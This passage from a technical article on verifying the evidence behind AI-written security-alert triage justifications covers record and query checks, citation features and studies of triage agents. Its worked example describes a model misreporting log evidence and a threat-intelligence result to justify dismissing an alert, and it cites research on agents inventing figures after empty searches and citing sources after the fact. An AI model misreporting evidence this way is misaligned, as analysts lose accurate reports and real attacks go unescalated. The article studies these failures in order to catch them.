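**Claim 4: Threat intelligence rates the script's SHA-256 hash clean.** The claim has no label, so the harness searches the transcript for a lookup with that hash and finds one. A separate file record shows that the hash belongs to the script and not to PowerShell. The lookup's saved response is "not found", which contradicts the claim.

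A fresh lookup that afternoon might also return "not found", or it might show that fourteen engines now flag the script. The model misreported the original result either way, but fourteen detections would give the analyst an urgent reason to act on WS-114. If the harness had instead found a "known good" result for PowerShell's hash, the program should have returned "not checkable", because that result belongs to another file.

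Claim 4 should say that the service has no report on the script, which is no reason to dismiss the alert. Tsegai and colleagues' triage system similarly instructs the model that makes the final decision not to call an alert a false positive solely because no corroborating threat events were found.

### Letting the model point and the software quote

A harness can prevent some of these errors by having the model choose only which record or field to quote, while the software inserts the stored text. The developer Simon Willison credits a version of this idea, called "Deterministic Quoting", to Matt Yeung.

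Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested a method in which a model writes ordinary sentences about data in named fields, but puts a field name wherever a value belongs. A program then replaces each name with the value. In the WS-114 case, the model might write "The software-deployment agent, {E2.ParentImage}, started PowerShell". The analyst would read "The software-deployment agent, winword.exe, started PowerShell". The sentence is still false, but the stored value contradicts the description beside it.

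Three of the researchers checked the basketball summaries by hand and judged more than 99.5% of the field references correct with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The method also catches references to fields that don't exist, because the program can't fill them in. In the worst of the text-generation tests, 4% of the outputs contained at least one such failure. The program replaced the missing value with "undefined", but for a security alert, it should report that the reference is fabricated.

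The researchers also asked 60 people to find errors in the summaries. Some summaries let readers see the source of a number by moving the cursor over it. People took 20% less time with these summaries but were no better at spotting errors. The time saved would be useful in a busy SOC, but the result gives no reason to expect analysts to catch more false claims just because they can open the source. The test used old models and sports statistics, so the accuracy and time results may not apply to logs.

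Some model providers offer a similar feature. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one in which the software divides each document into chunks and the model marks the chunks that support its answer. The software then converts each mark into a location and the text found there. A chunk is a sentence in plain documents, but the harness can define its own chunks for logs.

Anthropic's *Search results* explains how a tool can return results that the model can cite. Each result has a "source" field, which can hold an internal identifier, and one or more blocks of text. The harness could put the SIEM's record identifier in the source field, so that every citation includes the identifier of the record it cites.

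The model can only cite whole blocks. If the harness puts all 31 rows from a search into one block, a citation returns all 31. With one block per record, a citation returns a single record, or with one block per field, a single field such as the parent process. But smaller blocks give the model more chances to cite the wrong one. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models were much worse at locating the exact supporting passage than at citing the right document. One block per record is probably a sensible starting point, with a separate program to compare the fields.

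The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* stated that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", which covers only where a citation points. The later version omits this guarantee but describes the same mechanism, and an Anthropic example notebook states that the feature won't return citations to documents or locations the user didn't provide. A model using this feature therefore couldn't attach a citation to the nonexistent E9, but it could still write "E9" in its ordinary text.

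The feature doesn't guarantee that the model cites anything for a given claim, so Anthropic advises developers who extract several values to check that each one has a citation. A valid citation also doesn't make the model's own sentence true. The model could write that the deployment agent started PowerShell and correctly cite E2, even though the inserted quote shows Word as the parent process.

The medical test by Zhang and colleagues shows how large the gap can be between quotes that are genuine and quotes that adequately support a claim. Their models copied the quotes themselves, but the best ones copied almost perfectly, and using software to insert the same quotes would have left the same gap. All figures in the table are shares of the claims each model made. The last column includes claims for which another model found the missing evidence in the sections the first model had read.

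| Model | At least one genuine quote | Fully supported by its quotes | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most of Claude Opus 5's failures, the quote supported part of the claim. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote supported only the aspirin, not the starting week. The further search suggests that the models usually had the evidence but didn't quote enough of it. Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, but it did worse at every sentence length.

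A language model judged whether the quotes supported the claims. It agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases, although both annotators were among the researchers. Most models did better when told to quote support for every part of a sentence, but the gap remained. For alerts, requiring one claim per sentence and one field per claim would probably help, and would also make the program's comparison easier.

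Many harnesses require the model to answer in a fixed data format so that a program can read the result, and this requirement can conflict with the citation feature. In May 2026, Anthropic's interface rejected requests that combined its strict format option with citations, and AWS documented the same restriction for Anthropic's models on its platform. Anthropic no longer mentions the restriction in the later version of its page, but it warns that a prompt asking for only JSON, a common data format, may produce few or no citations. It recommends asking for one line per field and converting the lines to structured data afterwards.

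## Re-running attached queries and testing empty results

Claims 5 and 6 about WS-114 cite queries rather than single records, so a program has to check what the SIEM searched and whether the result fits the model's wording. As with threat-intelligence lookups, it can use both the saved result and the result of re-running the query, but testing an empty result usually also requires additional queries.

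### Checking the query before running it

The program should first confirm that the query attached to the justification is the one the harness executed. A model that copies a query into its text can drop a condition or change a time, and the analyst then reads about a search that never ran. The harness may also have changed the query before running it, as in the workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues, where it fills in the time window and adjusts the row limit. The harness should therefore attach the executed version instead of the model's copy.

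The program then parses the query into its tables, fields and conditions. If the SIEM ran the original query without errors, a syntax error in the attached text shows that the two differ.

The next step is to check every table and field against the SIEM's schema, which lists the tables and their fields. Microsoft publishes a parser for KQL that does this. Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*, used it to score model-written queries. They found that adding schema rules to a small model's prompt was no substitute for the check, because the share of queries with valid fields fell from 75% to 60%. The check matters even more in Splunk's search language, where a condition on a field that doesn't exist matches nothing, so the model would receive an empty result instead of an error.

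*Xpert* (2023), which describes an earlier system for recommending KQL queries, acknowledges that a query can pass the system's checks and still fail when it runs. A query can also run without errors but answer the wrong question.

The program should run the query through a read-only account, with a time limit and a row limit. Eilertsen and colleagues accept a model-written SQL query only if it is a single SELECT statement over one table, has a row limit and contains no words that could change data. Their harness also passes the start and end times separately from the query text. These rules are sensible, but a list of forbidden words can miss a harmful one, so the account's permissions should be the main protection. If the model writes a script instead, the script needs an isolated environment. Luo, Piet and Wagner (2026), in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*, run their scripts without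 access to the network or the file system.

Row limits can make the comparison wrong. The Oslo workflow returns at most five rows per query, which is enough to show a model some examples, but a query that matches 42 hosts would appear to match only five. The program should have the SIEM count all the matches before limiting the rows it displays.

### Claim 5: 42 events on two hosts

Suppose the alert fired on Tuesday 15 September 2026, and the harness executed Q1 in this form:

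```
ProcessEvents
| where EventTime >= datetime(2026-09-07)
    and EventTime < datetime(2026-09-14)
| where EventId == 1
| where CommandLine contains_cs "<Base64 text from record E2>"
```

The attached query searches the previous calendar week for process-creation records whose command line contains the same encoded text as the command on WS-114. Re-running it returns 42 rows. A check that compares the row count with the number in the claim would pass.

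The claim is about hosts, though, so the program has to count hosts. It adds one line to the query:

```
| summarize Rows = count(), Hosts = count_distinct(Host)
```

| Rows | Hosts |
|---|---|
| 42 | 2 |

This contradicts the claim. The program should also list the hosts with their counts, for example 30 runs on WS-031 and 12 on WS-077, so the analyst can look at those two machines.

If the saved result contains all 42 rows, the program can count the hosts there without querying the SIEM. Either way, it needs a unit for the number in the claim. The simplest solution is to make the model choose a unit for every number from a fixed list, such as events, hosts, users and addresses, with one way of counting for each. The program should also convert host names to one form before counting them, or a machine that appears as both "WS-031" and "ws-031.corp.example" will be counted twice. In KQL,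 `count_distinct` gives an exact count, unlike the more familiar `dcount`, which gives an estimate.

The phrase "the same command" in the claim also needs checking, because it depends on the last condition in Q1. If the model had searched for any command line containing "-EncodedCommand", the query would have returned every encoded PowerShell command in the company, and the count would not have been specific to this one. Base64 is case-sensitive, so the query needs `contains_cs` rather than the ordinary `contains`, which ignores case.

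The meaning of "last week" depends on the query's time window. With the relative window `ago(7d)`, a query run at 09:20 on 15 September would have covered the seven days up to that moment, including the event on WS-114 itself, so the alert would have counted as a precedent for dismissing that same alert.

### Why the same query can give a different answer

Re-running a query may not reproduce the evidence cited in an honest justification, because the SIEM's data has changed or the query now covers something else.

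| Cause | Effect on the second run | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Late logs | Extra records | They reached the SIEM after the first run |
| Expired retention | Missing records | All of them are older than the SIEM keeps |
| Changed permissions | Records missing or added, often for a whole table or customer | The original account and permissions give the original result |
| Relative time window | Records missing or added at the edges | The start and end times have moved |
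| Changed field extraction | Records no longer match, or match for the first time | The original text is the same but the extracted field differs |

A laptop that is offline over the weekend may upload its records on Monday with Friday's event times. The second run then returns a host that was not in the data available to the model. Comparing record identifiers from the two runs shows which records are new, and their arrival times show whether they were late. KQL's `ingestion_time()` function gives the approximate time a record arrived. If the SIEM stores that time, the program can use it to exclude records that arrived after the first run.

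Permission differences are harder to spot, because some systems hide the rows an account isn't allowed to see without reporting an error. If the checking program has wider access than the model's harness, it may find records that contradict a claim that was reasonable given what the model could see. If it has narrower access, it may wrongly reject an accurate claim. Running the check with the harness's own permissions avoids both problems. A second run with wider access can still show the analyst what the model could not see.

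Field extraction changes often. Luo and colleagues report more than 200 updates a month to the programs that turn raw logs into fields in Google's security platform. Most such changes affect only new records, but some SIEMs extract fields at search time, so an update can change the result of a query over last month's logs.

Fixed start and end times eliminate one of the causes in the table, and the saved result makes the others manageable. If the saved and re-run results differ, the program can treat them like the saved and fresh answers from a threat-intelligence lookup. If the saved rows are gone and the SIEM has deleted the originals, the claim cannot be checked.

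### How a search can come back empty by mistake

An empty result is harder to check than a count, because there are no records to inspect. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in commercial data services that language models use as tools. One service let callers search for people by seniority and company size. A search for "vp" returned 28,417 people, but the same search for "vice_president" reported success and returned none. When the company size was in the wrong format, the service also reported success, but it ignored the size and returned 160,884 people, the same number as when no size was given.

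Li and colleagues sent 219 slightly wrong requests to services from 27 vendors. When the machine-readable description of a service restricted the values it accepted, all 111 wrong requests in their comparison produced an error. When the restriction appeared only in text for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. The researchers work for the company whose software they used to reach these services, a conflict of interest they disclose.

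They also tested how a full agent responds to an empty result, which occurred in 94 runs. The agent tried a different value in 11 of those runs and never recovered the missing data. It told the user that nothing existed in 41% of the 94 runs and invented a figure in 12%. A query that is only slightly wrong can therefore lead to fabricated evidence as well as a false "none found".

A SIEM can fail in the same way as these other systems. KQL rejects a column that doesn't exist but accepts any text as a value. If the stored value is "outbound" and the model searches for "out", the query runs and finds nothing. The program can catch this by listing the values that occur in the column.

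Raw text searches have a similar weakness. One program may describe the same event in several ways, and a search for one phrase misses the other versions without warning. Luo and colleagues give the example of a failed login that appears in one line as "Failed password for root" and in another as "authentication failure; user=root". They counted 98 message formats for one remote-login service and 496 for Linux audit logs.

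### Claim 6: testing the empty result

The harness executed Q2 at 09:20, six minutes after PowerShell started:

```
NetworkEvents
| where EventTime >= datetime(2026-09-15T09:14:00Z)
    and EventTime < datetime(2026-09-15T09:20:00Z)
| where Host == "WS-114"
| where Direction == "outbound"
```

Q2 still returns nothing when it is re-run. This confirms that the model reported the result correctly, but not that WS-114 made no connection. Tsegai and colleagues link empty results to missed attacks, so the program has to find out why Q2 returned nothing.

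To check whether the source was sending logs, the program counts the past week's records in NetworkEvents by host. Hundreds of machines appear, but WS-114 doesn't. The count has to cover network records specifically because WS-114 is sending process records, including E2, and would pass a general test of whether it is in contact with the SIEM. Sysmon's default configuration, which leaves network events off, produces this pattern.

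If WS-114 had appeared, the program would still need to check the minutes around 09:14, because a source that sends logs every day can still drop out for an hour. A gap in those minutes would deserve attention, since attackers sometimes turn logging off.

**Which condition made the result empty?** Li and colleagues identified ignored filters by repeating a request without one of them. The same method helps to explain an empty result. These are invented counts for Q2:

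| Query | Records |
|---|---|
| Q2 as executed | 0 |
| Without the direction | 0 |
| With a window of seven days | 0 |
| Without the host | 18,204 |

Records come back only when the host condition is removed, so the time window and the direction don't explain the empty result. If two conditions were wrong at once, the query would still return nothing after removing either one alone. In that case, the program can start from the whole table and add the conditions one by one until the count drops to zero.

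The program must keep these test results separate from the evidence. Li and colleagues saw one model drop a filter after an empty result and get back more than 42 million unfiltered rows. Reporting such a count as the answer to the original question would be a new error.

The host condition may have failed because WS-114 sends no network records, or because it appears in them under another name. Searching for an event that certainly happened can show which. Suppose the company's update server logged WS-114 downloading a patch at 09:05. The program searches NetworkEvents for connections to that server at 09:05, without naming the workstation. If it finds the download under "ws-114.corp.example", Q2 used the wrong name, and the program can rerun it with the right one. If it finds other machines' downloads but not this one, the table doesn't hold WS-114's connections.

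The known event should be as similar as possible to the event being checked. A download from an internal server may never pass through the firewall, so it would be a poor test of the firewall's log. A SOC could create its own known events, for instance by having each workstation contact a harmless outside address every hour. Then there would always be a known event close to the time of an alert.

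**Would a wider search find something?** Once the program knows that a source covers WS-114, it can widen the search. Firewalls usually record addresses, not host names, so the program has to look up the address that WS-114 held that morning. If the company sends its web traffic through a proxy, the firewall records only the proxy's address, and the program has to search the proxy's log instead. The search should also cover more than six minutes, because a malicious script may wait before it connects to a server, and many firewalls write a record only when a connection closes. A connection that stayed open for an hour would be logged an hour after it opened.

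The SOC should decide in advance where a search can stop. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing agents, does this for claims that something did not happen. One of its questions is whether anyone wrote a report after a certain incident. To pass, an agent must correctly answer "no" and must also have searched the places the test lists as possible locations for the report. For a claim about outbound connections, the list might contain the workstation's network events, the firewall, the web proxy and the log of domain-name lookups. A program can compare such a list with the queries in the transcript. None of the five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues studied had such a check.

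The result for claim 6 is "not checkable", and the stated reason is that NetworkEvents holds no records from WS-114. If the firewall's log covers the workstation, passes the same tests and also shows nothing, the model may write "The firewall logged no outbound connection from WS-114 between 09:14 and 11:14". This is narrower than "No outbound connection followed", and an analyst can see that the evidence is limited to the firewall's log and those two hours.

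### How often model-written queries are wrong

Muzammil and colleagues ran the largest of the recent tests on a SIEM language. They gave nine models 230 plain-English questions from a Microsoft dataset and had them write KQL queries. They compared each query with a reference query for the same question. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model and method | Correct syntax | Valid fields | Right tables | Right filter fields | Right filter values |
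|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, question only | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5, with schema and examples | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, with schema and examples | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Small model's draft, corrected by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Nearly all the queries in the last row would run in a SIEM and pass a check of syntax and schema, but they often search different tables or use different conditions from the reference.

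The last three columns somewhat overstate the problem because they compare the text of two queries, not their results, and penalise a harmless extra condition as heavily as a wrong one. This probably explains part of GPT-5's strange fall when it received more help. The models are also older than the ones a SOC would choose in late 2026. The gap between valid and faithful queries is still large enough to justify a separate check, though I would not take 0.54 to mean that half the queries were wrong.

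The paper's opening example shows how easy the mistake is to make. The question is which devices connected to 89.12.55.1 in the last week, but the query filters on LocalIP, the device's own address, and checks only each device's latest successful connection. It finds devices whose latest successful connection came *from* that address. Because the query is valid KQL with valid fields, its result would look like an answer to the original question.

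Two related studies measured whether model-written queries run. *SynRAG* (Saju, Page and colleagues, 2025) gave a model excerpts from the SIEM's documentation and a list of permitted terms, then had it write queries for QRadar and Google SecOps from 40 plain-language descriptions. Of these queries, 85% ran without syntax problems, while every query written by the same kinds of model without this help needed changes. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (Saju and Azim, 2026) also gave the model similar queries from a stored collection, and 88% of the queries it wrote ran unmodified.

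A query that runs may still drop records. In one of Saju and colleagues' examples, an expert's query lists the destination, port, user name and bytes received for the past 24 hours. The model's version also requires all four fields to have values. Many network records have no user name, so the model's query would leave them out without warning, though the researchers regard the added condition as an improvement. If a justification cited an empty result from this query to claim that no connection took place, the result could be empty solely because of that condition.

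Saju and Azim also tested whether the evidence from their queries helped models choose the right reason for closing an incident. Accuracy rose from 73% to 85% for one model and stayed at 78% for another. Their headline improvement, from 78% to 90%, compares a single model without the evidence to a pair of models with it, so it can't be attributed to the queries alone.

Luo and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote short programs to answer 133 security questions from raw logs. On complex questions, such as finding bursts of failed logins, the models' programs had an average error rate of 0.10, compared with 0.34 for scripts like those an analyst might write in under ten minutes. On simple questions, the two were about equal. This is the most encouraging result of the group, and it comes from the newest models. The system asked the model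 to try again up to four times if a program crashed or broke the required output format. But a program that ran smoothly and missed one of the log's message formats did not trigger a retry, so its wrong answer was kept.

### Free queries and predefined queries

A SOC can avoid many of these errors by writing the queries itself and letting the model choose among them. Eilertsen and colleagues, at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, combined this method with model-written queries. Their model first saw an overview of a web server's network alerts. It could then choose up to four predefined queries, such as those for the most frequent alert types or the addresses that caused the most alerts, and write one SQL query of its own. It also had to choose keywords for a text search of the other logs.

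The researchers used two half-hour periods from a public dataset, one with an attack and one without. They ran each of four models 100 times on each period, then repeated the test with a version that based the final verdict on the overview alone. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Attack, overview only | Attack, with queries | No attack, overview only | No attack, with queries |
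|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 94 | 14 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 81 | 100 | 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 95 | 63 | 85 |

The searches made a big difference during the attack. In the quiet period the results were mixed, and GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time. A hundred runs on the same half hour show how consistent a model is, but they are weak evidence about other attacks.

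The study can't show whether predefined queries are better than free ones, because the full workflow offered both and the comparison version offered neither. The harness recorded whether each free query ran and whether it returned any rows, but the paper doesn't report those figures. The paper's sample model output includes a request for a predefined query called "timeline_alerts", which isn't on the paper's list of available queries, though the printed list may be incomplete. In a working system, the harness should reject any unrecognized query name and record the error. Otherwise, the model may report a result for a query that never ran.

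*SherAgent* (2026), a system for tracing attacks through logs, offers a little support for predefined queries. It attributes its more precise searches partly to SQL templates, which are queries with gaps for the model to fill in. Templates leave less room for error because an expert can test each one once, and the model then fills in only details such as a host name or a time.

Predefined queries can't cover every question, and none of those in the Oslo study could have answered claim 5 or claim 6. A SOC will probably want templates for the most common claims in its justifications and free-form queries for the rest. A template for "this command ran on *n* hosts" would count distinct hosts, and one for "no outbound connection" could run the coverage test first and, if it fails, return "no logs from this host" instead of an empty result. The model could still enter WS-141 instead of WS-114,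 so the program has to compare the values it fills in with the alert.

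## Checking whether the evidence supports the verdict

Suppose the model corrected every faulty claim about WS-114 but kept its verdict. The justification might then read: "User j.lee was logged on. Word started PowerShell. The threat-intelligence service has no report on the script. The same command ran 42 times on two hosts last week. NetworkEvents holds no records from this workstation. The alert is benign." The five statements about the evidence would pass the checks on records and queries, but none gives an innocent reason for Word to start an encoded command, so the verdict has no support.

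A model can also reach an unsupported verdict by omitting evidence. If the justification mentioned only j.lee's logon, every claim in it would be true, but the analyst would not learn about Word from it. Checking claims one by one catches neither problem, because both lie in the step from the claims to the verdict.

### The faithfulness score

A common way to grade a whole text is the faithfulness score, which is the share of its claims that the evidence supports:

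*F* = supported claims / all claims

In the original justification for WS-114, the evidence supports claim 1 and contradicts claims 2, 4 and 5, while claims 3 and 6 cannot be checked. The score is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is a good reason to reject the justification. But the corrected version above scores 5/5 and the version with only j.lee's logon scores 1/1, although neither supports the verdict, so a high score is little evidence that the verdict follows.

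The score also depends on how the program splits the text. If it counted the user, the host and the time in claim 1 separately, the same justification would score 3/8. A model could raise its score further by adding true but trivial claims, such as the name of the detection rule.

*DeepFaith* describes a system that uses this score to check incident reports. Several models first turn host and network logs into a graph of processes, files and connections, estimate how far an attack has progressed, and choose a response. Another module picks out the events, times and reasons that most influenced those models. A language model, LLaMA-2-13B, then writes a report from these outputs. The system splits the report into claims and matches each one with the outputs. If the score is below 0.8, the language model writes the report again.

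| Method | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.68 |
| Fixed template | 0.72 |
| Language model told to reason step by step | 0.75 |
| Full system without the check | 0.86 |
| Full system | 0.92 |

Most of the rise from 0.68 to 0.92 therefore comes from giving the model well-organised evidence and telling it to keep to that evidence. The check-and-rewrite loop adds only 0.06. Some of that gain is automatic, because the system rejects low-scoring reports and then grades the rest with the same score.

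The template's result is odd because a template copies its values straight from the evidence, so nearly all of its claims should count as supported. It also had the lowest rate of invented events, 5.2%, in a separate error analysis. The matching step may have rejected some accurate statements, which would make all five scores harder to interpret.

A threshold of 0.8 is too lenient for triage. In a worked example, the system accepted a report that scored 0.83. A justification with one false claim out of six gets the same score. If the only false claim about WS-114 had been that the deployment agent started PowerShell, the justification would have passed, even though that claim is the main reason for dismissing the alert. A SOC should require support for each claim that the verdict depends on, regardless of the average score.

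The more serious limit is that the system compares claims with the outputs of the upstream models, not with the raw logs. In the worked example, one of those models gave a probability of 0.78 that the attacker was moving between machines. A report that repeated this would count as faithful even if the estimate was wrong. And if the upstream models left out an important record, the check could not use it to find errors in the report. The same problem would arise in a triage system where one model summarises the query results, another gives the verdict, and the check uses the summary as its evidence.

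The error analysis also counts important evidence that a report omits, and the rate for the template is 22.5%. This measure would catch the version with only j.lee's logon, but it requires a complete list of the important facts. The upstream models supply that list, but a SIEM holds millions of records, and nobody has marked which ones matter for a new alert.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

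The word "faithfulness" has a second meaning in research on citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced what the model wrote. A model may instead generate an answer first and then cite a source that seems to fit, which they call post-rationalization.

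To test for this, they had Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked the question again. The new words added no information, so a model that relied on its original source should have kept citing it. Among the cases in which the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was relevant to the question and 12% of the time when it came from a random document.

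Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and better controls. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. Citations switched in this way for about one in seven cited sentences on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third set, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

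Their controls show how easily such a rate can mislead. In another version of the test, they put the copied words into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage in 79% to 90% of the new answers, but it cited the passage every time without the copied words, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited.

Khan and Bhuyan also point out another interpretation of their main result. Once the copied words are in the cartoon summary, the summary contains the answer, so the model may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. They tested three versions of the model trained further to find correct answers. None moved its citations significantly less often, and one moved them slightly more often on one set of questions.

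For a single alert, whether the evidence supports the verdict matters more than whether the model relied on it. If record E2 really showed the deployment agent starting PowerShell, an analyst could use that fact even if the model had chosen its verdict before reading the record. Reliance matters for predicting how the model will handle later alerts. A model that dismisses alerts because the rule usually produces false alarms, and then attaches a suitable record, may do the same when the rule catches a real attack.

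A SOC could test whether a model's verdict depends on the parent process by changing that field in a test copy of a record and running the investigation again. If the verdict never changes, the model probably isn't using the field. However, the model may also have good reason to keep its verdict if other records support it.

### How agents react when a search finds nothing

Tsegai and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of how triage agents get from evidence to a verdict. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, takes four days of recorded activity from a company-like network and replays it through Wazuh, a SIEM product. The recording includes an attacker who scanned web servers and later gained higher privileges on a machine. The benchmark uses 1,247 of the resulting alerts, including 225 from the attack. The agent receives one alert, searches the live SIEM for any other evidence it needs,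 and decides whether to escalate or dismiss the alert.

The researchers tested five ways of organising the work, all with GPT-4.1 and the same search tools.

| Approach | How it works | Maximum tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Reads the alert, makes a few searches and decides | 3 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the previous result | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 |
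| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising its verdict | 10 |

Using more tokens (the units of text that models process) did not produce better verdicts. Direct-Prompt used the fewest tokens and missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many and missed 70.2%. Self-Consistency sent the fewest alerts to analysts, 8.5%, partly because it dismissed more than half of the attacks.

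Attack alerts were much more likely to be dismissed when none of the agent's searches had returned a record.

| Approach | Attacks dismissed when no search returned a record | Attacks dismissed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |

For benign alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

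An agent that dismisses alerts after empty searches can still look successful because most alerts are benign. Across the five approaches, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks, so 18.4% of these dismissals were wrong. Dismissing alerts at random would have been wrong about as often, because attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample. The empty searches therefore did not help the agents identify which alerts were safe to close.

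These figures don't prove that the empty results caused the dismissals, since attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise. Comparing Direct-Prompt with ReAct gives some support for a causal explanation. On the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct. ReAct missed more attacks overall, apparently because it ended up with no records much more often. A stronger test would give an agent the same alert twice, once with the matching records and once with an empty result.

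The agents also did not search more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although dismissal is the riskier decision. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Three of the other approaches showed the same pattern. A SOC could reverse this pattern by requiring the coverage tests for empty results before any dismissal.

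### Asking the model to review itself

In two of the approaches, the model reviews its verdict with the whole investigation still in its context. Both times, the review made the results much worse. The table gives the F1 score for the agent's escalations, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
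|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong verdicts repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Correct verdicts broken | 79 | 132 |
| F1 before review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| F1 after review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

Reviewing with Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Reviewing with Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67, which is the more dangerous failure for a SOC.

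In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the same evidence. A harness that sends "Are you sure?" before accepting a verdict would probably have similar trouble, at least with this model, because the question gives the model a reason to change its answer but no new information about the alert.

### A separate challenger and a stricter rule for dismissal

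Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, the triage system whose append-only ledger and separate search component appeared in earlier sections. It divides the decision among three model roles:

1. The Strategist requests searches, up to five per round, and then commits to a proposed verdict with references to the evidence.
2. The Adversary receives the alert, the evidence and the proposed verdict, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for conflicting or missing evidence.
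3. The Judge reads both sides and the evidence, then either decides or asks for another round. There can be at most three rounds.

In one case, the alert reported a successful login to a mail account. The Strategist found seven logins from one internal address within three minutes and proposed, with a confidence of 0.95, that they were an attack. The Adversary replied that there were no failed logins and no outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting to the server would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. The Strategist had reported the logins accurately, so checking its citations would not have revealed any errors.

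To escalate an alert, the Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert. In the published prompt, the second ground for dismissal is instead that the alert's content shows no sign of attack tools, scanning or unusual behaviour. A model could meet this version without a thorough search, so a SOC that adopts the rule should write the required searches into it.

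The rule also works only if the citations are accurate. The original justification for WS-114 includes a harmless explanation, a software rollout, so it would meet the stricter requirement if nobody compared it with the records. AIDA prompts the Adversary to check first whether the cited facts appear in the evidence. A program can do this check more reliably by comparing fields, as it did with record E2, before any model judges the explanation.

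On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA did far better than the other approaches.

| | Five approaches | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts missed | 40.4% to 70.2% | 3.1% |
| Alerts sent to analysts | 8.5% to 14.0% | 18.4% |
| F1 | 0.371 to 0.744 | 0.958 |
| Cost per alert | $0.016 to $0.107 | $0.109 |

The analyst load is higher mostly because AIDA caught more attacks. It escalated about 230 alerts, of which 218 were attacks and 12 were benign. A perfect system would have escalated 225. But in a real SOC, attacks are a tiny fraction of the alerts, so nearly all the load would come from benign alerts escalated by mistake. If AIDA escalated benign alerts at the same rate, 12 in 1,022, a SOC with 10,000 benign alerts a day would get about 117 unnecessary escalations a day.

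### Where AIDA's improvement came from

The results don't support crediting the low miss rate to the Challenger and the Judge. The Judge overturned the Strategist's proposal in 31 of the 1,247 cases, each time correctly dismissing a benign alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. The review therefore reduced false alarms but didn't catch any attacks that the Strategist had wanted to dismiss.

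The researchers also removed roles one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of which were attacks. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Roles | Attacks missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

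The Strategist alone missed as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The other differences are small. The results show a statistically clear benefit from having a separate Judge instead of letting the Adversary decide, but not from having an Adversary at all.

The option of a further round can't explain the improvement either, because every GPT-4.1 investigation ended after the first round. The improvement most likely comes from the Strategist's searches and instructions. No attack alert reached a final verdict without any records, and only 10 of the 225 attack investigations had even one empty result, compared with 97 to 208 for the other approaches. AIDA also averaged 4.79 tool calls before a dismissal and 2.27 before an escalation. The Strategist is prompted to try other search terms and time windows when a search finds little, and to treat dismissal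 as the higher-stakes decision. A SOC could try similar instructions before adding two more model roles.

### How far the results apply

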